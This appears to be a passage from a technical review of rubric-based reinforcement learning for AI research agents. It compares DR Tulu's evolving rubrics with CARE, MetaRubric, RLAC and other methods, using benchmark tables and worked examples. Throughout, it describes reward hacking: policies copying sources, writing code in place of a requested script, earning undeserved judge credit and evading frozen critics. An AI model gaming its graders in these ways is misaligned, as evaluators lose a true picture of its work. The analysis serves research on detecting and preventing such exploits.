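The benchmark scores, the comparison with fixed rubrics and the run with random rewards show that the reports improved and that revision probably helped, but they don't measure whether the policy was exploiting the reward. The Python experiment measured an unwanted behaviour directly, but only on one question. The comparison of starting points and the drop in citations show that a policy's reward can diverge from the quality of its reports even while the rubrics are being revised.

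The detailed benchmark scores add some indirect evidence. In the Scale AI study, the medical policy trained on fixed rubrics wrote more complete answers that were much longer and less relevant. DR Tulu does not show that pattern. Between the supervised stage and step 4,000, its relevance score on SQAv2 rose from 91.0 to 98.8, and its readability score on DeepResearchBench rose from 39.5 to 42.4, though depth rose three times as much. Its SQAv2 answers average about 1,900 tokens, against 2,100 for Tongyi DeepResearch and 6,400 for OpenAI's agent. Heavy padding should have made these results worse. They don't show that revision prevented padding, because Shao and colleagues don't report the same detailed results for a policy trained on fixed rubrics for as long.

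Two of the benchmark judges were also used in training. GPT-4.1-mini, the training judge, grades ResearchQA, and GPT-4.1, which writes the evolving criteria, grades HealthBench. A policy that had learned to appeal to either model would have an advantage on the benchmark that model grades. Only SQAv2 and DeepResearchBench use judges from another company, Google's Gemini models, and DR Tulu gained 16.0 and 6.4 points on them. Those gains are less likely to come from learning to appeal to the training judge, although most of the SQAv2 gain is in citations.

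Short-answer questions offer another check, because a judge only has to compare the answer with a key. Shao and colleagues tested the model on SimpleQA, 2Wiki and WebWalker, which ask for facts that take some searching to find. Its reinforcement learning included no such questions.

| | SimpleQA | 2Wiki | WebWalker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the supervised stage | 75.5 | 66.5 | 31.9 | 58.0 |
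| Step 1,000 | 80.1 | 68.0 | 39.1 | 62.4 |
| Step 4,000 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 39.0 | 61.3 |

The policy clearly became better at finding facts, which a rubric exploit alone would not achieve, but all of that gain came by step 1,000. Over the next 3,000 steps, the average on the four long-answer benchmarks rose by 4.8 points while SimpleQA fell by 4.2, almost to where it started. With 1,000 questions, that drop is probably more than chance, though changes in Google's results between the two tests could have caused it. The drop might also mean that later training improved the writing in the reports more than the research behind them.

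The examples that Shao and colleagues published suggest that the exploit they name, copying sources word for word, began before reinforcement learning. One of the GPT-5 rollouts used in the supervised stage answers a question about artificial intelligence in education. Its opening paragraph has a sentence in GPT-5's own words, followed by text inside citation tags that reproduces, in order, 40 of the 45 words in a retrieved snippet. DR Tulu's printed answers have the same layout, with an uncited sentence followed by a cited restatement of a source. Any criterion against copying would therefore have had to undo a habit that the imitation data taught and the citation reward then reinforced. No one has measured how often the trained model copies or whether revision made it copy less.

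The Scale AI team used a panel of stronger judges to measure undeserved credit under fixed rubrics, and the same experiment on DR Tulu would answer the question. It would require one run with revision and one without, and the panel would need the search results as well as the answers. The code, the data and three checkpoints from the run with revision are public, so half of the material is available.

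## Other ways of revising a rubric during training

In RLER, the generator writes new criteria by comparing eight answers from the same policy, so the comparison doesn't reveal a weakness that all eight share. Other developers compare the policy's answer with an answer from another version of the policy, facts in an outside source, the original meaning of the rubric, or a reference answer written in advance. Some also train the rubric generator along with the policy.

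### An answer from an earlier policy

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gaps in a fixed rubric with a question on how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that adds an unrequested remark about solubility in acid.

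In the Online Rubrics method, the current policy writes eight answers to each question and a *control* policy writes eight more. The control is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. For each of eight pairs, made up of one answer from each policy, OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences that the existing rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. A further call removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria, and the judge then scores the answers on these and the original rubric.

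The instructions forbid o3-mini from adding criteria based on its own knowledge. Each criterion has to come from something in one of the two answers. This keeps out facts that o3-mini might invent, but a convincing false statement in one of the answers can still become a criterion.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general questions with human-written rubrics. The table gives the model's win rates on two benchmarks in which a judge compares its answers with another model's.

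| Rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus Online Rubrics, control is the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus Online Rubrics, control is the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The gain on AlpacaEval is up to 8.6 points, but only 2.4 to 3.5 points after correcting for judges' preference for long answers, so much of the improvement may come from longer answers. In separate runs on science and mathematics questions, accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with answer keys, rose from 36.2 to at most 38.1 percent, or about four more correct answers out of 198.

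The choice of control made little difference. Consecutive versions of a policy are nearly the same model, so the last row of the table amounts to comparing two answers from one policy, much as RLER compares eight. Having two answers to compare seems to help, since criteria drawn from single answers did worse on both benchmarks and lowered GPQA accuracy to 33.6 percent.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. The update computed from the rubric then differs from the ideal update by a limited amount:

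$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{missing}}|w_k|$$

Here the two *g*'s are the updates, the square root reflects how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in its parameters, and the sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. The argument assumes that the judge scores every listed criterion correctly and that each new criterion belongs on the complete list with the right weight.

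### Facts from an outside source

Online Rubrics cannot establish whether a statement in an answer is true. *RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, adds an external *validator*. A second model, the *critic*, reads an answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a doubtful fact in a biography or an input that may break a program. The validator then checks that one point. If the critic was right, it gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Training improves both models.

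The method rests on a simple observation. If an answer is correct only when it meets every criterion, its mark is the lowest mark it gets on any of them:

$$\text{correct}(y)=\min_{c}\,R(y,c)$$

If a critic always found an answer's weakest point, the rest of the answer would not need checking. Real critics can miss it, so an answer with an error can still earn a reward of 1.

The RLAC team trained Qwen3-8B on 120 biographies and tested it on 50 others. The validator was FactScore, which checks facts against Wikipedia. In eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65 to 89 percent. An older method that checks every fact reached 87 percent but needed 439,000 checks during training, compared with 77,000 for RLAC.

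A smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B shows what happens if the critic stops learning.

| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of the policy | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic led to a higher share of correct facts than the trained critic, but partly because the policy wrote fewer facts overall. By the end, about 81 percent of the facts that the frozen critic flagged as suspicious were correct, compared with about 82 percent of all the policy's facts, so the critic was doing no better than picking sentences at random. About 60 percent of the facts that the trained critic flagged were correct, so it was still finding errors at roughly twice the random rate.

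On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42 to 34 percent in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39 percent. The model trained against the frozen critic solved 92.1 percent of the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and the model trained against the other critic solved 93.3 percent, a difference of two problems. These results are good evidence that a policy learns to evade a fixed critic, but weaker evidence that evasion greatly reduces final performance.

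The validator matters more than the critic. When *RLAC* replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the policy ended slightly worse than it began. DR Tulu's judge has no such check on facts. A research agent could use retrieved pages as a validator, but RLAC's all-or-nothing mark suits long reports poorly, because a report with one wrong date still has value. A critic that only looks for false statements would also give no credit for covering an important topic.

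### A rubric generator that learns

RLER's generator, GPT-4.1, does not change during training, so it has to detect the same exploit separately for each question. A generator that learns alongside the policy could apply what it learned from one question to all the others.

*EvoLM* (2026) trains the policy for a set number of steps while the rubric generator stays fixed, then trains the generator for the same number of steps on pairs of the policy's answers in which one is preferred to the other. As the policy improves, the generator needs more specific criteria to tell the policy's answers apart. *EvoRubrics* (2026) shortens the cycle by updating both in every training step. The policy and the generator share one base model, and each has its own small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. After training, the generator can also write rubrics for new questions.

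*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) applies GRPO to the rubrics as well as to the answers, with Qwen3-8B writing both. For each question, the model writes eight candidate rubrics, and the training program tests them all on the same stored set of answers and reinforces the better ones. The experiments use 271,000 prompts from general chat, mathematics, code and science. The evaluations are mostly benchmarks of mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, and none resembles writing a research report.

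Training the rubric generator also requires a standard for what counts as a good rubric. RLAC uses Wikipedia or a test program as this standard. *EvoLM* uses preferences between answers, so any bias in those preferences passes into the rubrics.

*EvoLM* and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* also keep the judge frozen. Any improvement in the training signal therefore comes from the rubrics, but the judge's mistakes remain. The second paper's judge has only 1.7 billion parameters, and the Scale AI team found that policies exploit a weak judge far more than a strong one.

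Chen and colleagues also list RLCER, a method by Sheng and colleagues whose rubrics assess a model's reasoning steps rather than a finished answer such as a report. A research agent's search decisions could in principle be scored the same way.

### The original meaning of the rubric

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) treats the initial rubric as correct in intent but badly worded. It addresses a judge error it calls *vacuous credit*, in which the judge credits a criterion although the answer lacks the information or action that the criterion requires. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines vary, but the judge gives it full credit.

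In a test of how common this is, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, deleting everything that met the criterion and leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70 percent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general statements and left the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93 and 95 percent of cases, respectively.

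MetaRubric changes both the scoring and the rubric. The judge gives each criterion three marks between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports it. The lowest of the three counts:

$$\rho_k=\min\left(u_k^{\text{satisfied}},\;u_k^{\text{contained}},\;u_k^{\text{supported}}\right)$$

An answer to the stent question that never asks about location might get 0.9 for satisfaction from a lenient judge but 0 for content, so its overall score would be 0.

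Fan and Yoon also pair each training question with a *counterfactual* version in which one relevant fact differs, such as a patient's age of 60 instead of 40, and give each version its own rubric. Some criteria are the same in both rubrics, while others change with the altered fact. A stock answer that ignores the patient's age would do badly on at least one version.

The rubric changes only between stages of training. Fan and Yoon first group criteria by importance and by how they differ across the two versions, then adjust each group's weight. If *L* is the rate at which the policy fails a group's criteria and *L̄* is the average over all groups, the weight becomes

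$$w=\omega\,e^{\tau},\qquad \tau\leftarrow\tau+\eta\,(L-\bar L)$$

where *ω* is the starting weight and *η* sets how fast it moves. With *η* at 0.5, a group that the policy fails 70 percent of the time, against an average of 50 percent, gains about 10 percent in weight. Limits on *τ* keep a minor criterion from overtaking an essential one. RLER does nearly the opposite with a hard criterion, since it drops any active one that all eight rollouts fail.

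Next, a language model reads the policy's recent answers and proposes a clearer wording for one criterion, for example replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The program accepts the new wording only if it brings the judge's marks closer to a reference panel's on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the criterion still means what it meant in the initial rubric. RLER has neither check. Because the meaning must stay the same, MetaRubric can correct judge errors caused by loose wording but cannot add a requirement that the initial rubric left out.

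Fan and Yoon trained several small models on medical questions. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench:

| Training | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
| GRPO, fixed rubric | 10.6 |
| Dr. GRPO, fixed rubric | 13.3 |
| MetaRubric | 13.0 |
| MetaRubric without changes to wording or weights | 9.9 |
| New run on the final MetaRubric rubric, kept fixed | 9.0 |

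Most of MetaRubric's gain comes from revising the rubric, since the score drops by 3.2 points without revision. But training with a fixed rubric did just as well under Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. That division can magnify small scoring mistakes, so leaving it out may fix part of the same problem as revision. With Qwen3-8B, MetaRubric scored 0.6 points higher than Dr. GRPO.

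In the last row, a new model trained with the fully revised rubric did worse than one trained with the initial rubric. Fan and Yoon infer that the order of the revisions matters, because criteria suited to the mistakes a policy makes late in training may not help it early on. They trained each version only once, so the 1.5-point gap could also be due to chance.

### A reference answer

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's highest-scoring rollout with an answer written in advance. It uses only that rollout because, as Zhang and colleagues argued, scoring errors do the most harm among the top answers. If the policy has found a loophole, the answer that uses it will probably score near the top.

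Before training, GPT-4.1 is given each question's rubric and writes one reference answer. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 then check whether each answer meets the rubric, invents facts or contains unsafe material. Both models accepted 93.8 percent of 10,000 candidates, and Li and colleagues drew all 9,000 training questions from those. Human reviewers found one failure in a sample of 200.

During training, the policy writes 16 answers to a question, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marks whether each answer meets each criterion. The judge then reads the top answer alongside the reference, and CARE continues in one of two ways.

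The *repair branch* comes first. For each criterion that the top answer meets, the judge decides whether the answer does so in the same substantive way as the reference or by exploiting a loophole. The judge skips criteria that the answer fails, since a policy cannot have exploited a criterion that gave it no credit. Being longer, shorter, plainer or worse than the reference does not count as exploitation. If the judge finds a loophole, it rewrites the criterion or adds a new one, marked "Resist", that forbids the trick.

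In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the output be a script, and the policy wrote Python code. Comparison with a reference written as a broadcast made the mistake clear, and the judge added the criterion "Is the generated script a sports broadcast or announcement script, not a programming script?" In another case, a policy answered an Arabic prompt in a mixture of Arabic and Chinese, and the judge added a criterion requiring Arabic throughout.

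If the judge finds no loophole, the *sharpening branch* runs instead. The judge picks the largest real difference between the two answers and either works it into an existing criterion or adds a new one. The difference can favour either answer, so the rubric can come to demand more than the reference provides. For a question on how music affects plant growth, the rubric had asked for detailed examples and specific studies, but the judge had accepted general discussion of mechanisms. The reference cited particular experiments, so the revised criterion requires at least two named studies.

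Ordinary criteria count equally, and the score *r* is the share that the answer meets. The "Resist" criteria have a stronger effect:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y)=r(y)\prod_{k\,\in\,\text{Resist}} s_k(y)$$

Each *s* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single 0 makes the whole reward zero. Suppose the sports question has nine ordinary criteria and the one about programming scripts. On a plain average, a program that gets credit for all nine would score 0.9, while an honest broadcast that meets six of them and the one about scripts would score 0.7. The veto reduces the program's score to 0 and leaves the broadcast's at 0.7.

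In the bus example, answer A lost a point under RLER for listing findings without relating them to the decision, yet it kept a GRPO advantage of +0.97. A veto on that criterion would give A, B and C a reward of zero and an advantage of −1.19. It would also raise the advantage of F, the weakest answer in the group, from −1.48 to +0.19, because the three zeros pull the average down, although F itself would be no better. A veto stops an exploit quickly, but while many rollouts still contain the exploit, the update carries less information about which of the answers without it are better.

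### Why delay matters

Li and colleagues extend Zhang and colleagues' formula to a rubric that changes over time. Take a better answer *a* and a worse answer *b* to the same question. After *T* updates, the policy's preference between them is

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_T(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}+\sum_{t}\eta_t\,(q_a-q_b)+\sum_{t}\eta_t\,(e_{a,t}-e_{b,t})$$

Here *q* is an answer's true quality, *e* is the rubric's scoring error for it at step *t*, and *η* is the size of the update. The two sums work against each other if the rubric overrates *b*, because true quality favours *a* at every step while the error favours *b*.

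Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to write either answer, *a* is better by 0.10, the rubric overrates *b* by 0.15, and *η* is 1. The net push towards *b* is 0.05 per update. After 20 updates the preference is −1, which makes *b* about 2.7 times as likely as *a*. If a revision then cuts the error to 0.05, the push reverses, but the policy needs another 20 updates to undo the earlier shift and make the answers equally likely again.

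The time between visits to a question therefore matters. Li and colleagues report that a revised rubric takes effect when its question next comes up, about 94 steps later. Their run lasted 300 steps, so each question came up about three times, and at most two rounds of revision could affect the policy. RLER avoids this wait for new criteria by applying them to the answers that prompted them.

### What the reference answer adds

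Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on instructions people had given to chatbots. They tracked its progress on 300 other prompts, using Gemini 3 Pro to compare the model's answers with GPT-4.1's reference answers. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against exploitation delayed the decline to about step 220. With the sharpening branch alone, the win rate rose fast but fell after about step 200. With the repair branch alone, it was stable but levelled off early. Only the full method kept improving, reaching a win rate of 47 percent at step 300.

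The declines fit the usual pattern of over-optimization, and the two branches seem to cover different weaknesses. Because GPT-4.1's answers guided the revisions, the policy's rising win rate against GPT-4.1 could partly reflect imitation. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the policy with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, which was not used in training, and the policy's win rate against it rose from 16 to 69 percent. They repeated the whole run with three random seeds and got a 45 percent win rate against GPT-4.1 each time. These figures look rounded to whole percentages, which would hide small differences between runs.

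The next table gives scores on two benchmarks: InfoBench, which breaks instructions into separate requirements, and Arena-Hard.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Base | InfoBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 0.5 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.2 | 2.0 |
| Fixed rubric plus two general criteria | 82.0 | 2.4 |
| Online Rubrics | 79.0 | 3.2 |
| Repair branch without reference answers | 77.4 | 4.4 |
| Repair branch without the veto | 80.8 | 3.4 |
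| Repair branch | 82.9 | 5.3 |
| Sharpening branch | 81.1 | 9.3 |
| CARE, both branches | 83.9 | 10.7 |
| Imitating the reference answers, no rubric | 82.2 | 1.3 |

On InfoBench, two methods that revise the rubric without a reference answer did worse than a fixed rubric. When Li and colleagues removed the reference from the repair branch and changed nothing else, its score fell 5.5 points, to 3.8 below the fixed rubric. This suggests that unreliable revision can be worse than none. On Arena-Hard, however, both methods beat the fixed rubric.

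Online Rubrics beat a fixed rubric in Rezaei and colleagues' own experiments but not here on InfoBench. People wrote the fixed rubrics in those experiments, whereas a language model wrote the ones here, so whether revision helps may depend on the starting rubric.

On InfoBench, CARE beat the fixed rubric by 2.7 points and simple imitation of the reference answers by 1.7 points. Its lead over a fixed rubric was 3.1 points with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.0 points with Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues also highlight FollowBench, another instruction benchmark, where CARE raised the untrained model's score on following a requested style from 48.0 to 94.7, compared with 91.0 for the fixed rubric.

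To test the judge's accuracy directly, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 review the repair branch's decisions. Both models agreed with the detection in 95.2 percent of cases when the judge had the reference and in 65.3 percent when it did not. Human reviewers, who checked 200 cases, agreed in 99.1 and 67.1 percent. So about a third of the detections made without a reference were doubtful, and with a veto each of those can cancel the reward of honest answers. The review seems to cover only the loopholes that the judge reported, so it doesn't estimate how many the judge missed. Training with CARE took 41 percent longer per step than with a fixed rubric.

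### The charge that other methods only add criteria

Li and colleagues say that the rubrics in Online Rubrics and RLER grow without limit because both methods only append new criteria. This is wrong for RLER, whose program prunes the active criteria to at most five after each scoring. Online Rubrics does not accumulate criteria either, according to its published algorithm, which empties the set of new criteria at the start of each step. A useful criterion against an exploit therefore disappears after one update unless o3-mini happens to write it again.

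This criticism applies more to CARE than to the methods it criticizes. CARE instructs the judge to keep every criterion it does not rewrite, and it sets no limit on the number of criteria. The list can grow only a little with three visits per question, but over the fourteen visits in DR Tulu's run it could gain a dozen or more criteria, including vetoes the judge added by mistake.

A narrower version of the criticism does hold, because RLER never rewrites a persistent criterion. A loophole in one of the initial criteria therefore stays open for all 4,000 steps. The generator can only offset it by adding another criterion, which may be dropped later, whereas CARE can close the loophole directly.

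The other complaint is that RLER has nothing reliable to compare answers against when it looks for exploits. This is partly fair, since the generator's own judgment decides which of the eight answers are good. But the generator also reads the search results of all eight rollouts, which CARE's judge does not have, and for a factual report those may be more useful than a model answer. The 65.3 percent figure does not settle the question because it comes from a different judge reading one answer to a chatbot prompt, without rival answers or sources. Li and colleagues cite RLER but did not run it, so no experiment compares the two methods.

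### From chatbot prompts to research questions

The methods differ in what they compare answers with, and also in how close their tests come to a research agent.

| Method | What the answer is compared with | Training tasks | Policy searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLER | Seven other rollouts and their search results | Research reports | Yes |
| Online Rubrics | An answer from an earlier policy | General and science questions | No |
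| RLAC | Wikipedia or a program test, on one doubtful point | Biographies, code | No |
| MetaRubric | The initial rubric's meaning and a panel's marks | Medical questions, dental images | No |
| CARE | A reference answer | Instructions to chatbots | No |

Zhu and colleagues also trained a policy that searches, but with a fixed rubric. CARE's results on chatbot prompts therefore apply to research agents only if research questions can have reference answers. Li and colleagues state the assumption that a task must have reliable rubrics and at least one valid reference response.

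This works even when an open question has no single best answer. Many good reports on electric buses are possible, and CARE needs only one of them. The repair branch needs even less, because a reference that is mediocre in other respects can still show that an empty heading on lifetime costs is a trick, as long as it contains a real comparison of costs. The sharpening branch depends more on the reference, because it turns differences between the two answers into requirements. If the reference stresses battery chemistry and the policy's report stresses the city's budget, the judge may write a criterion for chemistry that the person asking never wanted.

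A reference report is harder to check than a reference answer to a chatbot prompt. Two language models can read a short answer and spot an invented fact or a missed instruction, but to check a report with forty cited claims they would have to open the sources. Reports also cost more. Shao and colleagues put the cost of OpenAI Deep Research at about $1.80 per question on one benchmark, so reports for DR Tulu's 9,000 training questions would cost roughly $16,000 before checking.

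References also go out of date. CARE writes them once, and DR Tulu's training took 70 days. If the policy found a winter trial published after the reference was written, a judge without access to the source would have to decide whether the new figure was real or made up. The instruction that the policy may be better than the reference helps only if the judge can tell when it is.

A strong model's report may itself contain the exploit. One of the GPT-5 rollouts that DR Tulu was trained to imitate copied a snippet almost word for word. If that rollout were the reference, the judge would rate a policy that copies its sources as meeting the criteria in the same way, and would not revise the rubric.

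Building questions the way Zhu and colleagues do would avoid some of these problems. A model could write the reference from the documents used to build each question, and a checker could compare every claim with those documents. The policy also searches a fixed collection during training, which keeps the reference from becoming outdated relative to the sources. Running CARE on those 9,000 questions and comparing it with RLER and the questions' fixed rubrics would be a practical first test on research agents.

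## Failures that revision can introduce

Revising a rubric during training creates risks that a fixed rubric does not have. Researchers have measured some of these risks, mostly on tasks other than research reports. Others are inferences from RLER's published algorithm. Several come from RLER's rule for choosing active criteria, which drops any criterion on which all eight rollouts score the same and favours those with the widest spread of scores.

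### An exploit that all eight rollouts share

Suppose all eight reports on electric buses consist mainly of sentences copied from their sources. Even if the generator writes a criterion against copying with a weight of −1, every report's score and the group average fall by the same amount, so no report's advantage changes. The program then drops the criterion because all the reports scored the same on it.

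Copying is a plausible example of this failure, which is inferred from the algorithm. At least one of the GPT-5 rollouts that DR Tulu learned to imitate contains copied text, so copying may have been common from the first step. If a policy copies in 95 percent of its rollouts, all eight rollouts in a group contain copied text 66 percent of the time.

Showing the generator a better answer would not solve the problem. An answer from an earlier policy, as in Online Rubrics, or a reference answer, as in CARE, could reveal the copying, but if all eight reports copied, they would get the same penalty and GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the group's average reward. CARE's veto would do worse here, because it would give every rollout a reward of zero and the policy would learn nothing from the other criteria either. CARE keeps its criterion, though, so the veto would affect training once a rollout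 stopped copying.

This happens because GRPO computes its expected reward from the group itself. Proximal Policy Optimization, which uses a separate model to predict the reward, would penalize a shared fault for a while, because all eight rewards would fall below the prediction. That penalty would discourage the sound parts of the reports along with the copying, and it would fade as the predictor adjusts.

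In the other 34 percent of groups, at least one report contains no copied text. The generator can then write a criterion that works immediately, if it detects the copying and ranks that report higher. It may not, because sentences copied from professional sources can read better than the policy's own.

The persistent criteria apply throughout training and still separate the eight reports by content, so a copied report that omits charging equipment earns less credit than one that includes it. Training can therefore keep improving coverage while the copying continues. A developer who expects a particular exploit could add a persistent criterion against it to every rubric. The program would never drop that criterion, and the first report to avoid the exploit would be rewarded without the generator having to write a new one. To apply a criterion against copying, the judge would also need to see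 the snippets.

### Requirements that no rollout meets yet

The same rule drops a criterion that all eight rollouts fail, however important it is. An active criterion might require the bus report to state which assumptions would reverse its conclusion, such as a fall in diesel prices. If none of the eight reports does this, the criterion is dropped. The generator is unlikely to write it again soon, because Shao and colleagues instruct it to produce only criteria that distinguish the answers it has been given.

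If the policy names such assumptions in one rollout out of a hundred, at least one of eight rollouts will do so on 8 percent of visits to the question. A criterion that persisted for fourteen visits would have a 68 percent chance of rewarding the behaviour at least once, but the program would drop an active criterion on the first visit 92 percent of the time.

That loss is inferred, but there is measured evidence that rubrics often omit something they should contain. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens et al., 2026) develops a list of rubric flaws from 85 rubrics in five collections, two written by experts and three by language models. One of the expert collections is for research agents. Three experts labelled each rubric, and pairs of them agreed on 87 percent of labels. In a comparison of the two kinds, 47 percent of the human-written rubrics and 37 percent of the model-written ones had no criterion for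 some checkable requirement of the request. RLER can add a missing requirement by comparing answers only if at least one of the eight answers already meets it.

Half marks help a little, since a report that hints at the role of diesel prices might get 0.5 and create some spread in the rewards. Splitting a demanding criterion into easier steps would probably help more. Another simple change would be to drop criteria that every rollout meets but keep, for a few more visits, those that every rollout fails. In MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon go further and raise the weight of criteria that the policy often fails, although a higher weight has no effect in a group where every rollout fails.

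### Forgetting a criterion that everyone meets

In the worked example, the program dropped the criterion on depot charging times because all eight reports gave them, so the rubric no longer rewards including them. If training on other questions makes the policy write shorter sections on infrastructure, the charging times may disappear from its bus reports, and the question is not used again for about 280 steps. The generator must then detect the omission without a record of the old criterion. If all eight new reports leave the times out, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

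Eight successes are also weak evidence that the policy has learned to meet a criterion. If the policy meets a criterion in nine rollouts out of ten, the criterion has less than a one-in-five chance of remaining after three visits, even if no other criterion competes for its place. The program may therefore drop the criterion while a tenth of the reports still fail it.

It is uncertain how quickly a policy relapses, and the closest measurement is for a different reward. DR Tulu's citation quality held up for at least 650 steps after the team switched off the citation reward, then fell at some later point. That is more than twice the usual interval between visits to a question, so a well-learned habit may last until the next visit. A habit learned from a few visits to one question would probably be lost more easily.

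Keeping a record of earlier revisions would reduce the risk. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks and repairs a rubric before training begins. Its program records each attacking answer, its outcome and the accepted repairs, and the model that rewrites the rubric uses this record to avoid undoing old repairs. RLER could give its generator a similar list of dropped criteria, which would add some input text but no judge calls. RLER could also rescore two randomly chosen dropped criteria each time a question came up, and return any that separated the rollouts again. This would add 512 judge calls per step to the 2,560 needed for a ten-criterion rubric.

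### Criteria with random scores

Random scores also spread widely, so a wide spread does not always mean that a criterion is useful. Suppose the generator writes "keeps the reader's needs in mind" for the bus question, and the wording is so vague that the judge gives or withholds credit at random, with equal probability. In 93 percent of groups, the standard deviation will be at least 0.43. That would be enough to displace the criterion on the end of purchase grants, which held the last of the five places with 0.33. Only rollout D had raised that point, and it would lose credit for it to a criterion that is scored at random.

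The idea that revision selects noisy criteria is an inference, but the worked example suggests how much it could matter. Adding one criterion with a weight of 1 that is scored by coin toss would supply about an eighth of the variance in the group's rubric points, and adding five would supply about two-fifths. Purely random scores don't push the policy in any particular direction, so they would mostly slow its learning. Real judges are rarely that random, though. A judge that can't tell whether a report keeps the reader's needs in mind may respond to its tone instead, and the policy can learn to produce that tone.

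Judges grade inconsistently, as GPT-4.1 did when it graded the same HealthBench answers repeatedly, and a single judging error can change the direction of an update. Fan and Yoon replayed recorded groups of rollouts and found that removing one undeserved award could reverse the sign of a rollout's advantage. In the bus example, withdrawing G's credit for the heater trial would change its advantage from +0.15 to −0.55.

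Qi and colleagues also tested whether the variance in a rubric's total scores predicts which flaws experts had found in it. GPT-5 mini wrote four answers to each prompt, and GPT-5.2 scored them with the rubric. The researchers measured the accuracy of the predictions with F1, calculated over flagged rubrics instead of matching words.

One flaw is *low signal*, meaning that a rubric gives nearly equal scores to answers of different quality. Variance predicted this flaw with an F1 of 0.52. Flagging every rubric would have scored about 0.49 if a third of them had the flaw, roughly the share in the comparison of human and model-written rubrics. Variance was therefore almost useless for detecting low signal, even though it seems better suited to finding that flaw than any other.

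It did better on *ungrounded* rubrics, which require the judge to check a fact without supplying it. Its F1 was 0.72, the best of any method tried, compared with about 0.62 for flagging everything. A judge that has to guess at facts may give unstable scores, so high variance could be a warning sign, though low variance could also identify some of these rubrics. The test used whole rubrics and answers from one model, so it is only weak evidence about single criteria in RLER.

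A program could detect much of the noise by having the judge score each new criterion twice and dropping the criterion if the scores disagree. With five new criteria for each of 32 questions, this would add 1,280 calls per step, a 50% increase over the calls a ten-criterion rubric already needs. This check would not catch errors that the judge makes consistently.

### Criteria that repeat the policy's own errors

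RLER's generator gets its information about a topic from what the policy found, so it can also pick up the policy's errors. Suppose five of the eight bus rollouts cite a blog that puts the winter loss of range at 60 percent, and three cite a transit agency that measured 25 percent. The generator finds the blog's figure in most of the search traces and may write a criterion that rewards it. A split of five to three gives a standard deviation of 0.48, so the criterion would probably survive. GRPO then reinforces the five rollouts, later rollouts cite the blog more often, and the search traces the generator receives appear to agree even more on the blog's figure.

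Eight rollouts from one policy are not independent evidence, because they tend to search in similar ways. The same feedback could also reinforce the policy's style. If the policy often divides its reports into many short sections, the rubric generator may come to treat this as a sign of good organization.

Fan and Yoon warn that revising a rubric from the policy's answers risks "drifting toward what the policy already does". They give this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result. The factuality check on DR Tulu's evolving criteria refuted none of the claims in the criteria, but it ignored claims that could not be verified.

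The most self-referential run was the one that used Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model, as both generator and judge and gave the generator no search results. Shao and colleagues compared it with the main run after 1,000 steps:

| | SQAv2 | Average of the other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| After the supervised stage | 72.3 | 48.5 |
| OpenAI's models as generator and judge | 85.8 | 50.8 |
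| Qwen3-8B as generator and judge | 85.3 | 49.3 |

The policy still improved according to the benchmarks' own judges, so the loop did not collapse. Shao and colleagues conclude that RLER does not depend on a stronger model. But most of the gain is on SQAv2, where the separate citation reward contributes. On the other three benchmarks, the run with Qwen3-8B gained 0.8 points and the main run gained 2.3. A weaker judge could explain that difference without any self-reference. The difference could also be due to chance, since rl-research lists a four-benchmark average of 60.8 for the main run at the same step, while this comparison lists 59.6.

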